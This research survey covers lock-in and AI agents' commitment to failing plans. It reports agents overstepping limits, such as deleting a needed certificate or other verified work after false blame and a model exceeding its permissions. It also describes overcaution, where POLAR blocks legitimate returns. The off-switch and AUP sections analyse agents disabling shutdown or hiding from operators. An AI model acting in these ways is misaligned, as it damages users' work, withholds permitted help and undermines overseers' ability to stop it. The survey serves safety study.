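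Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time. Half of the customers are A-fans, who value A at 10 and B at 7. The others are B-fans, with the values reversed. For everyone, each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. The order of arrival is random, and it might go like this:

| Customer | Type | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
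|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-fan | 10 | 7 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B-fan | 8 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A-fan | 11 | 8 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A-fan | 12 | 8 | A | 2 |
| 5 | B-fan | 10 | 11 | B | 1 |
| 6 | A-fan | 13 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 7 | A-fan | 14 | 9 | A | 3 |
| 8 | A-fan | 15 | 9 | A | 4 |
| 9 | B-fan | 13 | 12 | A | 5 |

The ninth customer prefers B but chooses A because so many others already have. From then on everybody chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. At the start, A and B were equally likely to win. A lead of two customers raises A's chance of winning to 75%, and on average the market locks in after 16 customers. Persuading the ninth customer to choose B would have taken a payment of slightly more than 1. After another 50 customers, the payment would have to be more than 52.

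In this run the two technologies are equally good. Arthur also gives an example in which the worse one wins. All customers now have the same tastes, and the value of each technology depends on how many people have already adopted it:

| Earlier adopters | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first customer compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. Every later customer does the same, because B never gets the users it needs to improve. By the hundredth customer, A is worth about 20, whereas B would have been worth about 34 if everyone had chosen it. Yet each customer took the better option available, given what earlier customers had done, so this is a case of local justification spread across a whole population.

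### Is inefficient lock-in common?

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that Arthur's model is consistent, but doubt that it describes many real markets. They argue that if B would be so much better, somebody can profit by getting it started. In Arthur's example, suppose a company owns B and pays early customers the difference between B's value and the 10 they would get from A. After about 20 customers, B is worth 10 without the payments, so they can stop. The payments total about 63, which the owner could recover many times over by charging for a technology that ends up worth 14 more than its rival. Arthur's model leaves out such owners, and its customers don't consider what later customers will do.

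The owner does have to act early. If 100 people have already adopted A, a new customer gets 20 from it, so the owner has to subsidise B until it has about 54 users, which would cost about 435, nearly seven times as much. Investors therefore face Collingridge's dilemma just as governments do, because the owner has to recognise B's potential and raise the money while B still looks much worse than A.

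In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of dependence on the past. In the first, earlier choices determine what people use but do no harm. In the second, people regret the result, but they chose as well as they could with the information they had. In the third, a better outcome was available and people could have known it at the time. Only the third shows that a market failed, and Liebowitz and Margolis think convincing examples of it are very rare.

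The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived even though August Dvorak's later layout was much faster. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found that much of the evidence for Dvorak's layout came from tests he had helped to run. A better-controlled US government study in 1956 found no advantage in retraining QWERTY typists to use it. If the layouts are about equally good, people keep QWERTY because switching isn't worth the trouble, and their choice isn't inefficient.

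These arguments weaken the claim that markets often fail through lock-in, but they are less reassuring about irreversible plans. An agent can choose as well as anyone could with the information available and still learn too late that its plan was poor. It then has regret without a mistake, but the result is still bad and hard to change. The market remedy also needs an owner who can charge for the better option. Nobody owns the option of keeping a wetland undrained, or of not building a dangerous technology, so nobody can borrow against its future value.

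### AI developers' stopping rules

Some AI developers have written rules for when they would stop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their capabilities. This commitment set a minimum target in advance, much like the ones Simonson and Staw found effective.

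Anthropic's rewritten policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a reasonable argument for such a condition. If one developer pauses and its rivals do not, less careful companies may build the same dangerous systems slightly later. A pause is worth more when the developer is far enough ahead to use the time for safety work. But developers are most tempted to cut corners when a rival is close behind, which is when the condition lets them continue. The company also judges the size of its own lead. In the experiment with managers, a stopping rule worked when someone else imposed it but did little when the managers had set their own.

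A newcomer with no past investment in Anthropic would face the same competitors and might drop the pledge too, so changing the rule doesn't prove escalation. The change does show that a company can withdraw this kind of commitment when circumstances make it hard to keep, so outsiders should not rely on it as they would on a law or an enforceable contract.

OpenAI stopped at a late stage in September 2026, when it shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. It did so after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its permissions. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the news to the Wall Street Journal. By then the company had paid for most of the development and only had to release the model to start earning from it. The pull to continue should be strongest at this point, whether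 it comes from bias or from the low remaining cost.

Shelving a release is much easier than abandoning a half-built railway. OpenAI loses revenue and perhaps customers while it waits, but it has nothing to demolish and can still release the model if it fixes the fault.

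## Do present AI agents persist with failing plans or take steps that cannot be undone?

Some do, but less consistently than the psychology experiments might suggest. When researchers gave a language model a version of Staw's investment task, it usually moved money away from the failing project. In longer tasks, some models persisted with an unworkable approach after repeated failures, while others gave up or damaged sound work. Most of the longer tests used *AI agents*, which here means language models that can search documents, edit files or use other software, and that choose each action after seeing the result of the last.

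### Staw's experiment with a language model

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran 6,500 trials on o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Their first study copied Staw's design, with the model in the role of the financial executive. They told the model that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgement, to stress its responsibility for its choices.

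The table shows how much of the second-round $20 million went, on average, to the division chosen the first time, in millions of dollars.

| Who made the first choice | How the division did | Staw's students | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same decision-maker | Badly | 13.1 | 4.7 |
| Someone else | Badly | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| The same decision-maker | Well | 9.2 | 14.4 |
| Someone else | Well | 8.4 | 14.2 |

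o4-mini gave most of the money to whichever division had done better. It gave slightly less to a division that had done badly if it had chosen that division itself, the opposite of what Staw found. Barkett and colleagues call this behaviour rational, but the task has no correct answer to check that claim against. The result does show that o4-mini did not escalate in the setting where Staw's students did.

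In the second study, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. After bad results, it never backed a proposal to reinvest in the failing division, but it backed moving the money elsewhere only 12.6% of the time. After good results, it backed moving money away from the successful division 85.8% of the time. The paper presents these figures as further evidence of sound cost-benefit reasoning. The refusal to reinvest after bad results fits that interpretation, but the model's greater support for leaving a successful division than a failing one does not.

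The third study paired two copies of the model, which exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding how much more to give a division that had done badly. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one copy decided and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when they decided as equals. If this result holds up, developers who have several agents review a plan may not be able to rely on one agent to catch the others' mistakes.

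There are reasons to wait for a replication. The study is hard to compare with the first one because it had no condition in which one model decided alone, and because it counted how often escalation occurred instead of measuring average amounts. The published table is also inconsistent. It gives the average share for consumer products as 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, the same numbers as the escalation rates, but gives the average over both groups as 0.487. The groups were almost equal in size, so those shares would average about 0.73.

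In the fourth study, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over 20 years. His stock options depended on the division, his job was at risk, he was getting divorced, and he had a child's college fees to pay. On average, the model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

Barkett and colleagues compared that figure with an even split rather than with a version of the story without the pressures, so nobody can tell which pressures mattered. A real executive with those stock options would also have a selfish reason to fund the division. The model may have correctly predicted what such an executive would do without having any tendency to escalate in its own work.

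The researchers acknowledge that they tested one main model on hypothetical investments. In each trial the model responded to a scripted story within a few messages, so it had not spent days on a project or built anything it would have to abandon.

### Do other models honour sunk costs?

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. He varied whether the prompt named the effect being tested, whether the story was a textbook one or an invented project, and whether the model had instructions to be agreeable or sceptical. Past spending did not make the model more willing to continue under any combination of these conditions. In people, according to the estimate Bose uses, past spending raises the rate of continuing by about 35 percentage points.

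Bose's results on conformity suggest a reason to distrust role-play. In an experiment by Solomon Asch, people gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line because everyone else in the room had given it. When Bose ran this task without a label, gpt-oss-120B never followed the group, but it did so 83.3% of the time when he told it that it was taking part in a replication of Asch's experiment. A model can therefore produce a well-known bias when the prompt indicates that people are expected to show it. The executive prompt in Barkett and colleagues' fourth study contained heavy hints of this kind, including a mention of sunk costs.

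Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, found that three older models showed biases in judgement. The researchers asked each question with and without a detail that might distort the answer, and the detail shifted answers by 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. Those figures combine the effects of sunk costs, anchoring on irrelevant numbers, neglect of base rates and a preference for the status quo, so they don't show how much sunk costs contributed.

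In the same tests, instructions meant to counter these judgement biases made accuracy 4.4% worse. Huang and colleagues had more success with *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal signals while it is working. It reduced bias scores by 26% to 32% across several kinds of bias. But when they used it against judgement biases in one of the models, that model lost up to 19 percentage points on tests of its general abilities.

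*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a game in which people tend to keep pursuing a goal long after a better one is available. Language models matched this pattern to varying degrees, and most differed from the human average. A designer therefore needs to test each model to find out whether it shares this human weakness.

### Dead ends in longer tasks

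A stronger test gives the agent a history of failure and lets it choose what to do next. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built small collections of invented documents and asked agents questions that required linking four facts. An agent could search or open a document up to 12 times. Before it began, the researchers inserted ten steps into its history. These steps either followed a line of search that led nowhere or were neutral steps of the same length and format.

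Xiao and Yu counted an agent as changing course if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the productive line. The table shows how much less often each model changed course after the dead end than after the neutral history.

| Model | Fall in the rate of changing course, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 |
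| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 |

Eight of the nine models always changed course after the neutral history, so most of the models affected by the dead end still found the productive line in the great majority of runs. The smallest differences were ten runs or fewer. Even so, ten failed steps should make an agent more likely to try something else, and they made most of these models less likely to.

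Self-justification does not seem to be the cause. Xiao and Yu also described identical earlier work as either the agent's own or someone else's, and detected no difference in how often agents changed course. In Staw's experiment, by contrast, personal responsibility made the difference. If the record of failed work is what holds an agent back, a new agent that takes over the decision may also get stuck if it receives the full history. It may do better with only the question and a short list of what has failed, but the study did not test that.

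A wrong idea at the start can be more damaging than a dead end. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol fell by 42 percentage points and that of GPT-5.6 Luna by 43.5. Both also came across contrary evidence much less often. Haiku 4.5 lost 15.2 points even though its searches turned up contrary evidence as often as before. The three larger Claude models in this test lost no accuracy. Telling an agent to look for evidence against its idea may not help, because in some of Xiao and Yu's exploratory tests agents opened more of that evidence and became less accurate.

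An agent can also commit too early without any suggestion from a user. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested agents that answer questions by following links through a network of facts. Accuracy fell quickly as the questions required more links, mainly because agents picked the step that looked best at the time and could not recover from a poor early choice. Letting them consider more options at each step delayed the problem but did not remove it. This is a small-scale case of local justification, since each step can be reasonable given the agent's current position, even if an earlier mistake put it there.

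In much longer runs, the failures look more like breakdowns than bad choices. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes results from Vending-Bench, which tests agents at running a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely got out. Running out of memory doesn't appear to explain the breakdowns, because they did not clearly coincide with the model's working text filling up. Vending-Bench dates from early 2025, and developers have since replaced the models in its first results, so those results are weak evidence of how often current agents break down.

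More recent models still have difficulty recognising when not to act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one version of the task and decline the other. The best model got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models were 21 percentage points more accurate on the tasks they should carry out. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, with 91.7% accuracy on tasks it should carry out and 43.6% on tasks it should decline.

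### Giving up too soon

Other agents give up too early. *Agon* (2026) describes an automated research system that would conclude from one negative result that an idea did not work. Its designers point out that first experiments often fail because of a bug in the code. They report this from experience and give no rate.

Such a habit could make an agent abandon many good ideas. Suppose half of all ideas are sound, a sound idea fails its first test 70% of the time because of bugs, and an unsound idea always fails. After one failure, an idea still has a 41% chance of being sound, and an agent that stops there abandons 70% of its sound ideas. After three failures, if the bugs are independent, the chance drops to about 26%, and stopping is easier to defend.

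*ComplexMCP* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that use software tools. They often abandoned a task after a temporary error, when they could have tried again or used another tool. The paper attributes GPT-5's mediocre score partly to this.

One reason may be that a language model has no separate place to keep a commitment. The agents in Tileworld stored their current plan separately, and their programs determined when to reconsider it. A language model's plan is usually part of a growing record of text. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) tested an agent on video games with and without an external store that kept track of its commitments. The agent never abandoned its plan with the store and always did without it, but the researchers could measure abandonment in only two of the three runs without the store. The result therefore does little more than suggest a larger experiment.

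### When someone wrongly blames the agent

An agent can also destroy work that it has already finished correctly. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested how agents respond when someone falsely blames their work for a later problem. They wrote 365 tasks in areas where agents work with files and online services, and ran 14 recent models on them using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each test has four stages:

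1. The agent either takes over correct work, with saved evidence that it is correct, or does the work itself and checks it.
2. A message or a file blames that work for a later fault, without saying how to fix it.
3. The agent decides what to do. The facts that would settle the matter are on a system it can't reach, so the right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.
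4. The researchers replay a fixed set of later events on whatever the agent has left behind.

In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a mismatch. The agent can see that a ticket approved the certificate and that no replacement exists. The replay then attempts 60 secure connections to the site, which all succeed if the approved certificate is intact and all fail if the agent has removed or altered it. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that the service needed the certificate and deleted it anyway.

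Mao and colleagues scored each run on whether the agent accepted the blame, whether it used the evidence in favour of its work, and what share of the replayed events failed. Another language model judged the first two, agreeing with human experts in 85% and 88% of the runs the experts checked, respectively. The third was calculated without a judge. The *over-correction rate* is the share of runs in which the agent did any damage.

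The share of runs in which a model damaged the work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax M2.7. It was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made a harmful change. The strongest models more often cited the evidence that the work was right and changed it anyway, as Opus 5 did in more than half of its damaging runs.

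On average, agents were 7 percentage points less likely to resist the accusation by citing evidence when they had just done the work than when they had inherited it. If they behaved like people justifying their own decisions, they should have defended the work they had just done more firmly. Average damage was about the same in both cases, and slightly lower for new work.

How the accusation reached the agents also mattered. When it appeared in the project's standing instructions, agents accepted it and made the destructive change in 39.7% of runs. The effect of the surrounding software varied by model. Grok 4.5 did damage in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, a rival program, while MiniMax M3 did less damage in OpenCode.

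Mao and colleagues then tested three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3, using four such programs. The first was a written rule requiring the agent to find new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work. The second was a gate on irreversible actions, which blocked a deletion or reversal until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action a second time. The third applied the same gate only when the agent's recent messages looked like a false confession or a failure to use the evidence.

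| Safeguard | Over-correction rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | |
| Written rule | 13.2% | 69% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 11.9% | 72% |
| Gate that responds to warning signs | 10.8% | 74% |

The written rule did nearly as well as the gates, and it did more to stop agents from accepting blame. But the gates can prevent damage even after an agent has accepted blame.

But every complaint in this test was false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would get a perfect score. Mao and colleagues leave justified complaints to later work. The gate prevented damage in about 30 of every 100 runs. If it also delayed a necessary repair in 60 of every 100 cases where the complaint was justified, and damaging correct work were ten times as bad as a delay, the gate would be worthwhile unless more than 83% of complaints were justified. If the two were equally bad, it would be worthwhile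 only when fewer than a third were justified. An organisation whose users usually complain for good reason should therefore measure the delays before adopting the gate.

### Which actions can an agent undo?

A gate on irreversible actions must be able to recognise them, and the danger is not always visible in the action itself. In July 2025, a product manager described losing files to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, an incident the technology site Ars Technica also covered. He had asked the agent to move his files into a new folder. By his analysis, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On his computer, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist gives the file the folder's name, so each file overwrote the one before.

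Moving a file is normally easy to reverse, but here it destroyed data because an earlier step had failed and the agent had not checked it. This is one user's account, not an independent investigation, but it shows how an agent can lose data without a harmful instruction or an obviously dangerous command.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose sorting an agent's possible actions into five classes before it acts.

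| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Reading a file | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leaves an acceptable difference | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
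| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or an unlimited amount of effort | Closing a browser tab with unsaved text | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing will recover it | Sending information to an outsider | Never act without explicit permission |

If an action has several effects, the hardest to undo determines its class, and any tool the system doesn't recognise counts as R4. The classes measure only how well someone can recover from an action, so a restorable action may still do serious harm before anyone undoes it.

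An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The agent, or the person it acts for, can already put that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

A log of payments might meet the first condition, for example, but the agent still cannot take the money back from the recipient. Deleting a public message does not meet the third condition, since people may already have read it.

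Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use. Most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 (57%) R4. The labels are their judgements about a particular collection of tools, and don't show how often agents take irreversible steps in practice.

### Restoring the past can erase later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested undoing an action after other people have continued working. In one test, an agent edited one paragraph of a file and a colleague later edited another. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit, but it also erased the colleague's edit in all four versions of the file. A method that merged the changes removed only the agent's edit. If both had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

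The same thing happened with a database. An agent created a table, and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also destroyed the new row. A check that only compared the database before and after would have counted this as a complete success.

Sometimes the undo command removed the wrong thing. An agent recorded a change in Git, a system programmers use to record successive versions of their code, and a colleague then recorded another. The usual command for undoing the last change removed the colleague's change from the project's current history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived.

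An action can therefore be reversible at first and become irreversible once someone builds on it. HS2 Ltd has the same problem with its viaducts, but the agent's version is smaller and develops within minutes. A label assigned before the action describes the situation at that moment, so it needs a time limit or a check for later changes.

Whether an action can be undone can depend as much on the circumstances as on the action itself. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, Chrome's open-source version and Firefox recovered unsaved text from a simple text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered text from a more elaborate editor. The name of the action, "close tab", is therefore not enough to tell whether the text will survive. The tests used different versions and settings, so they don't show that one browser is generally safer.

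These difficulties also affect the labels. Sufi reviewed a sample of the tools with AI assistance, approving most of the ratings in batches that an AI system had proposed. The final ratings matched the draft labels in 75 of 148 cases. In 67 of the other 73, he rated the action as harder to undo than the draft did. Sufi is a coauthor, so his review is not independent evidence of accuracy, and some of the differences come from unclear rules, such as whether a notification to other people counts as an effect. But a system that relied on the draft labels would have allowed some actions that Sufi would have stopped.

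### Blocking actions without an inverse

Another approach is to make the system look for a way back before each action. POLAR, which Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, designed for small AI models, blocks an action unless it can find a sequence of further actions that would reverse it. A person first writes down which tools can reverse which others, under what conditions and at what loss. The system then gives each step of the reversal a score between 0 and 1:

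- exact reversal: confidence that the reversal works
- partial reversal: confidence × (1 − share lost)
- no reversal: 0

POLAR scores a whole sequence by its weakest step and blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80, so a single irreversible step is enough to block it. If the confidence is 0.95 and cancelling a booking loses 10% of its value, the score is 0.855 and the booking can go ahead. If cancelling loses 20%, the score is 0.76 and POLAR blocks the booking.

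Waghmare and Sufi classify actions by how recoverable they are and leave the operator to decide how to respond. The tested version of POLAR always refuses. Kang and colleagues ran six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. POLAR raised the average task reward in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The table gives some of the gains and losses, on a scale from 0 to 1.

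| Model and task | Without POLAR | With POLAR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B, airline | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| gpt-oss-120B, airline | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| gpt-oss-120B, shop | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, shop | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The weaker models gained most in the airline tasks, possibly because they made many mistaken changes to bookings, some of which POLAR stopped. In the shop tasks, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which are irreversible but which customers may legitimately want. Blocking a legitimate request avoids an irreversible step but leaves the task undone.

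It is also unclear whether searching for a way to reverse each change helped. In another test on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues removed almost all the permitted reversals, so that POLAR blocked nearly every change. The reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system, a difference well within chance. They did not measure how much harm POLAR prevented, because they had no independent record of which blocked actions would have been harmful.

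Instead of refusing, an agent can ask the user. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental Microsoft system in which the user edits and accepts a plan before the agent begins, can pause the agent at any time, and approves high-stakes actions. A customer who wants to return a pair of shoes could then confirm the return. POLAR also has a mode that asks for confirmation, but Kang and colleagues had no reliable results for comparing it with refusal.

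## Can an optimiser be built to keep options open and accept being stopped?

A gate on irreversible actions restrains an agent from outside, but the agent may still be aiming at whatever the gate blocks. Researchers have therefore also tried to change what the agent aims at. Some designs penalise it for every option it destroys, while others remove its incentive to resist being stopped. Both approaches have had some success in small simulated worlds. Neither fully solves the problem, partly because an agent can arrange a plan so that stopping it would cause large losses, without interfering with its own off switch.

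### Charging for lost options

Designers often specify a goal badly and correct it when they see the result. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) points out that the correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed something needed to achieve the correct goal. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine, its designers can't undo the damage by correcting the robot's goal, however fast they respond. But an agent that keeps many options open will probably keep the right one open too, even if nobody has told it which one that is.

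Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure options by the situations an agent can still reach. At each step the agent receives:

task reward − β × penalty

The weight β sets the size of the penalty for losing options. A penalty lets the agent break eggs when the task is to make an omelette, but still gives it a reason to walk round a vase rather than knock it over. A flat ban on irreversible steps would prevent the agent from making the omelette at all, because breaking eggs can't be undone.

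The simplest penalty is 1 whenever the agent can no longer return to an earlier state. But this charges the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss over all possible states:

penalty = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(now; *s*), 0)

Here *N* is the number of states and the sum runs over every state *s*. *R*(*x*; *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*, and ranges from 0 if it never can to 1 if it certainly can. The baseline is a state used for comparison, such as the one that would exist if the agent had stood still.

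One of Krakovna and colleagues' tests uses a *gridworld*, a simulated room divided into squares. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per move, and a box blocks its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right. The agent can push it back from there but ends up on the far side of the box, so neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting arrangement.

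Suppose an agent that stood still could reach 40 arrangements of itself and the box, compared with 36 after pushing the box right and 10 after pushing it into the corner. The penalties are then 4/40 = 0.1 and 30/40 = 0.75. If the routes take seven and five moves and β is 10, the totals are:

| Route | No penalty | Simple penalty | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, box in the corner | 45 | 35 | 37.5 |
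| Long, box to the right | 43 | 33 | 42 |

Only relative reachability makes the long route better. In the real experiment, too, agents with this penalty learned the safe route, while agents with the simple penalty put the box in the corner. But Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept whichever did best on a hidden score that counted the harm. A designer who doesn't know what harm to expect can't choose β that way.

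Counting states also gives odd results. If a room contains 100 vases, breaking the first makes half of all arrangements unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking the second adds 0.25, and breaking the other 98 adds less than 0.25 in total. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

Turner and colleagues measure options by goals instead. In *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the agent has its main task and a set of auxiliary goals, and it pays for changing how well it could pursue them:

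penalty = Σ |*Qᵢ*(action) − *Qᵢ*(doing nothing)|
reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

*Qᵢ* is how much the agent could achieve towards auxiliary goal *i* after the action, and the scale is the total it could achieve towards all the auxiliary goals if it did nothing. Suppose it could achieve 6 and 4 towards two auxiliary goals by doing nothing, but 6 and 1 after some action. The penalty is 3 and the scale is 10, so with λ at 0.67 the agent loses about 0.2 of reward.

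The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble the correct goal. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. The weight λ roughly represents how wrong the designer thinks the main goal might be. λ works like the shadow tax on acting early in the two-period waiting example, except that the designer has to guess the rate. When λ was above 1, the agents never finished their task, which had a reward of 1, because finishing ended the run and left them unable to pursue any auxiliary goal.

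AUP penalises an agent for gaining ability as well as for losing it. An agent that expects its operators to shut it down could keep more options by hiding from them, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives a similar reason for penalising any change. Krakovna and colleagues note that such a penalty can also discourage improvements that people want.

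### What would have happened otherwise?

Both penalties depend on the baseline, and each obvious choice can make the agent behave strangely. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for irreversible changes it didn't cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, agents took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

An agent penalised for deviating from a baseline in which it never acted may undo its own good work. In another test, an agent earned a reward of 50 for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so keeping it intact counted as a deviation. Suppose the penalty is 1 per step and 18 steps remain. Leaving the vase off the belt brings 50 − 18 = 32, while putting it back after one step brings 50 − 1 = 49. With several versions of the penalty, agents rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the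 vase back.

Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalised once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. But this *stepwise* baseline can miss delayed effects. In one of their examples, an agent will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. One auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with each later step worth 99.6% of the one before, so staying on forever is worth 250. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, which is worth 249. The penalty for disabling it immediately is therefore only 1, and the simplest version of AUP failed this test. The remedy is to simulate doing nothing for several more steps after each choice, which requires a good model of the world.

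Doing nothing can be a poor baseline for measuring side effects, because it is sometimes dangerous. If a car on a winding road will crash unless the agent steers, the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee, since the spill is no worse than the crash. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but one like this is hard to define for every task. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) explains that the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default rather than a safe course of action, and leaves open how to choose it.

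### Harm that the agent's model leaves out

An agent can be penalised only for changes that its model represents. Suppose a cleaning robot's model includes the furniture but not the drains. If it pours solvent down the sink, it can still reach every state in its model, so the penalty is zero. Adding more auxiliary goals doesn't help, because they all depend on the same incomplete description of the world. A wide search makes this worse for the same reason that it produces overrated plans. Among many candidates, the agent will favour plans that destroy options missing from its model.

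The amount of calculation is another obstacle. Twenty objects that can each be whole or broken have over a million arrangements, and exact relative reachability compares every pair of states. AUP needs less calculation, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that AUP scales to complex environments. Faster calculation still doesn't add what the model leaves out, such as the drains.

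### The off-switch game

If the agent's model may be wrong, it helps to have someone who can stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would want to let a human switch it off. A robot has a plan worth *U* to a human, but is unsure what *U* is. It can carry out the plan without allowing interference, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

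A human who knows *U* will allow the plan when *U* is positive and stop it otherwise, so the result is always the larger of *U* and 0. A robot deciding alone has to make one choice for all the possibilities. On average:

waiting for the human = E[max(*U*, 0)]
best choice without the human = max(E[*U*], 0)

The first value is never lower than the second, and it is higher whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Suppose *U* has the same payoffs and odds as in the two-period example, +50 with probability 0.6 and −60 with probability 0.4. Waiting for the human is then worth 30, the same as waiting for news in that example, and acting alone is worth 30 − 24 = 6.

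The robot has this incentive only because the human's choice depends on *U*. If a lightning strike were equally likely to switch it off whatever the plan was worth, waiting would be worth 3, and the robot would do better to protect itself.

People also make mistakes. If the human judges the plan correctly with probability *q*, waiting is worth 30*q* − 24(1 − *q*), which exceeds 6 when *q* is above 56%. So the robot should defer even to someone whose judgement is only slightly better than a coin toss. As the robot becomes surer of its plan, the human must be more accurate for deferring to be worthwhile.

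| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | How often the human must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 30 | 56% |
| 80% | 28 | 40 | 77% |
| 95% | 44.5 | 47.5 | 94% |
| 99% | 48.9 | 49.5 | 99% |

A robot that is completely certain should defer only to someone who never errs. This is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. But a robot can also be certain and wrong. If it has picked its plan from a thousand candidates without correcting for the optimiser's curse, it will be overconfident and defer too rarely.

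Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × *k* − |μ| × *c*

Here *k* measures how strongly the human's approval rises with the plan's true value, and *c* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain about the plan, and less when it rates the plan highly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

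Designers could make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. It would then defer more, but it would also choose worse actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions available, so extra doubt would do more harm to a robot that searches widely.

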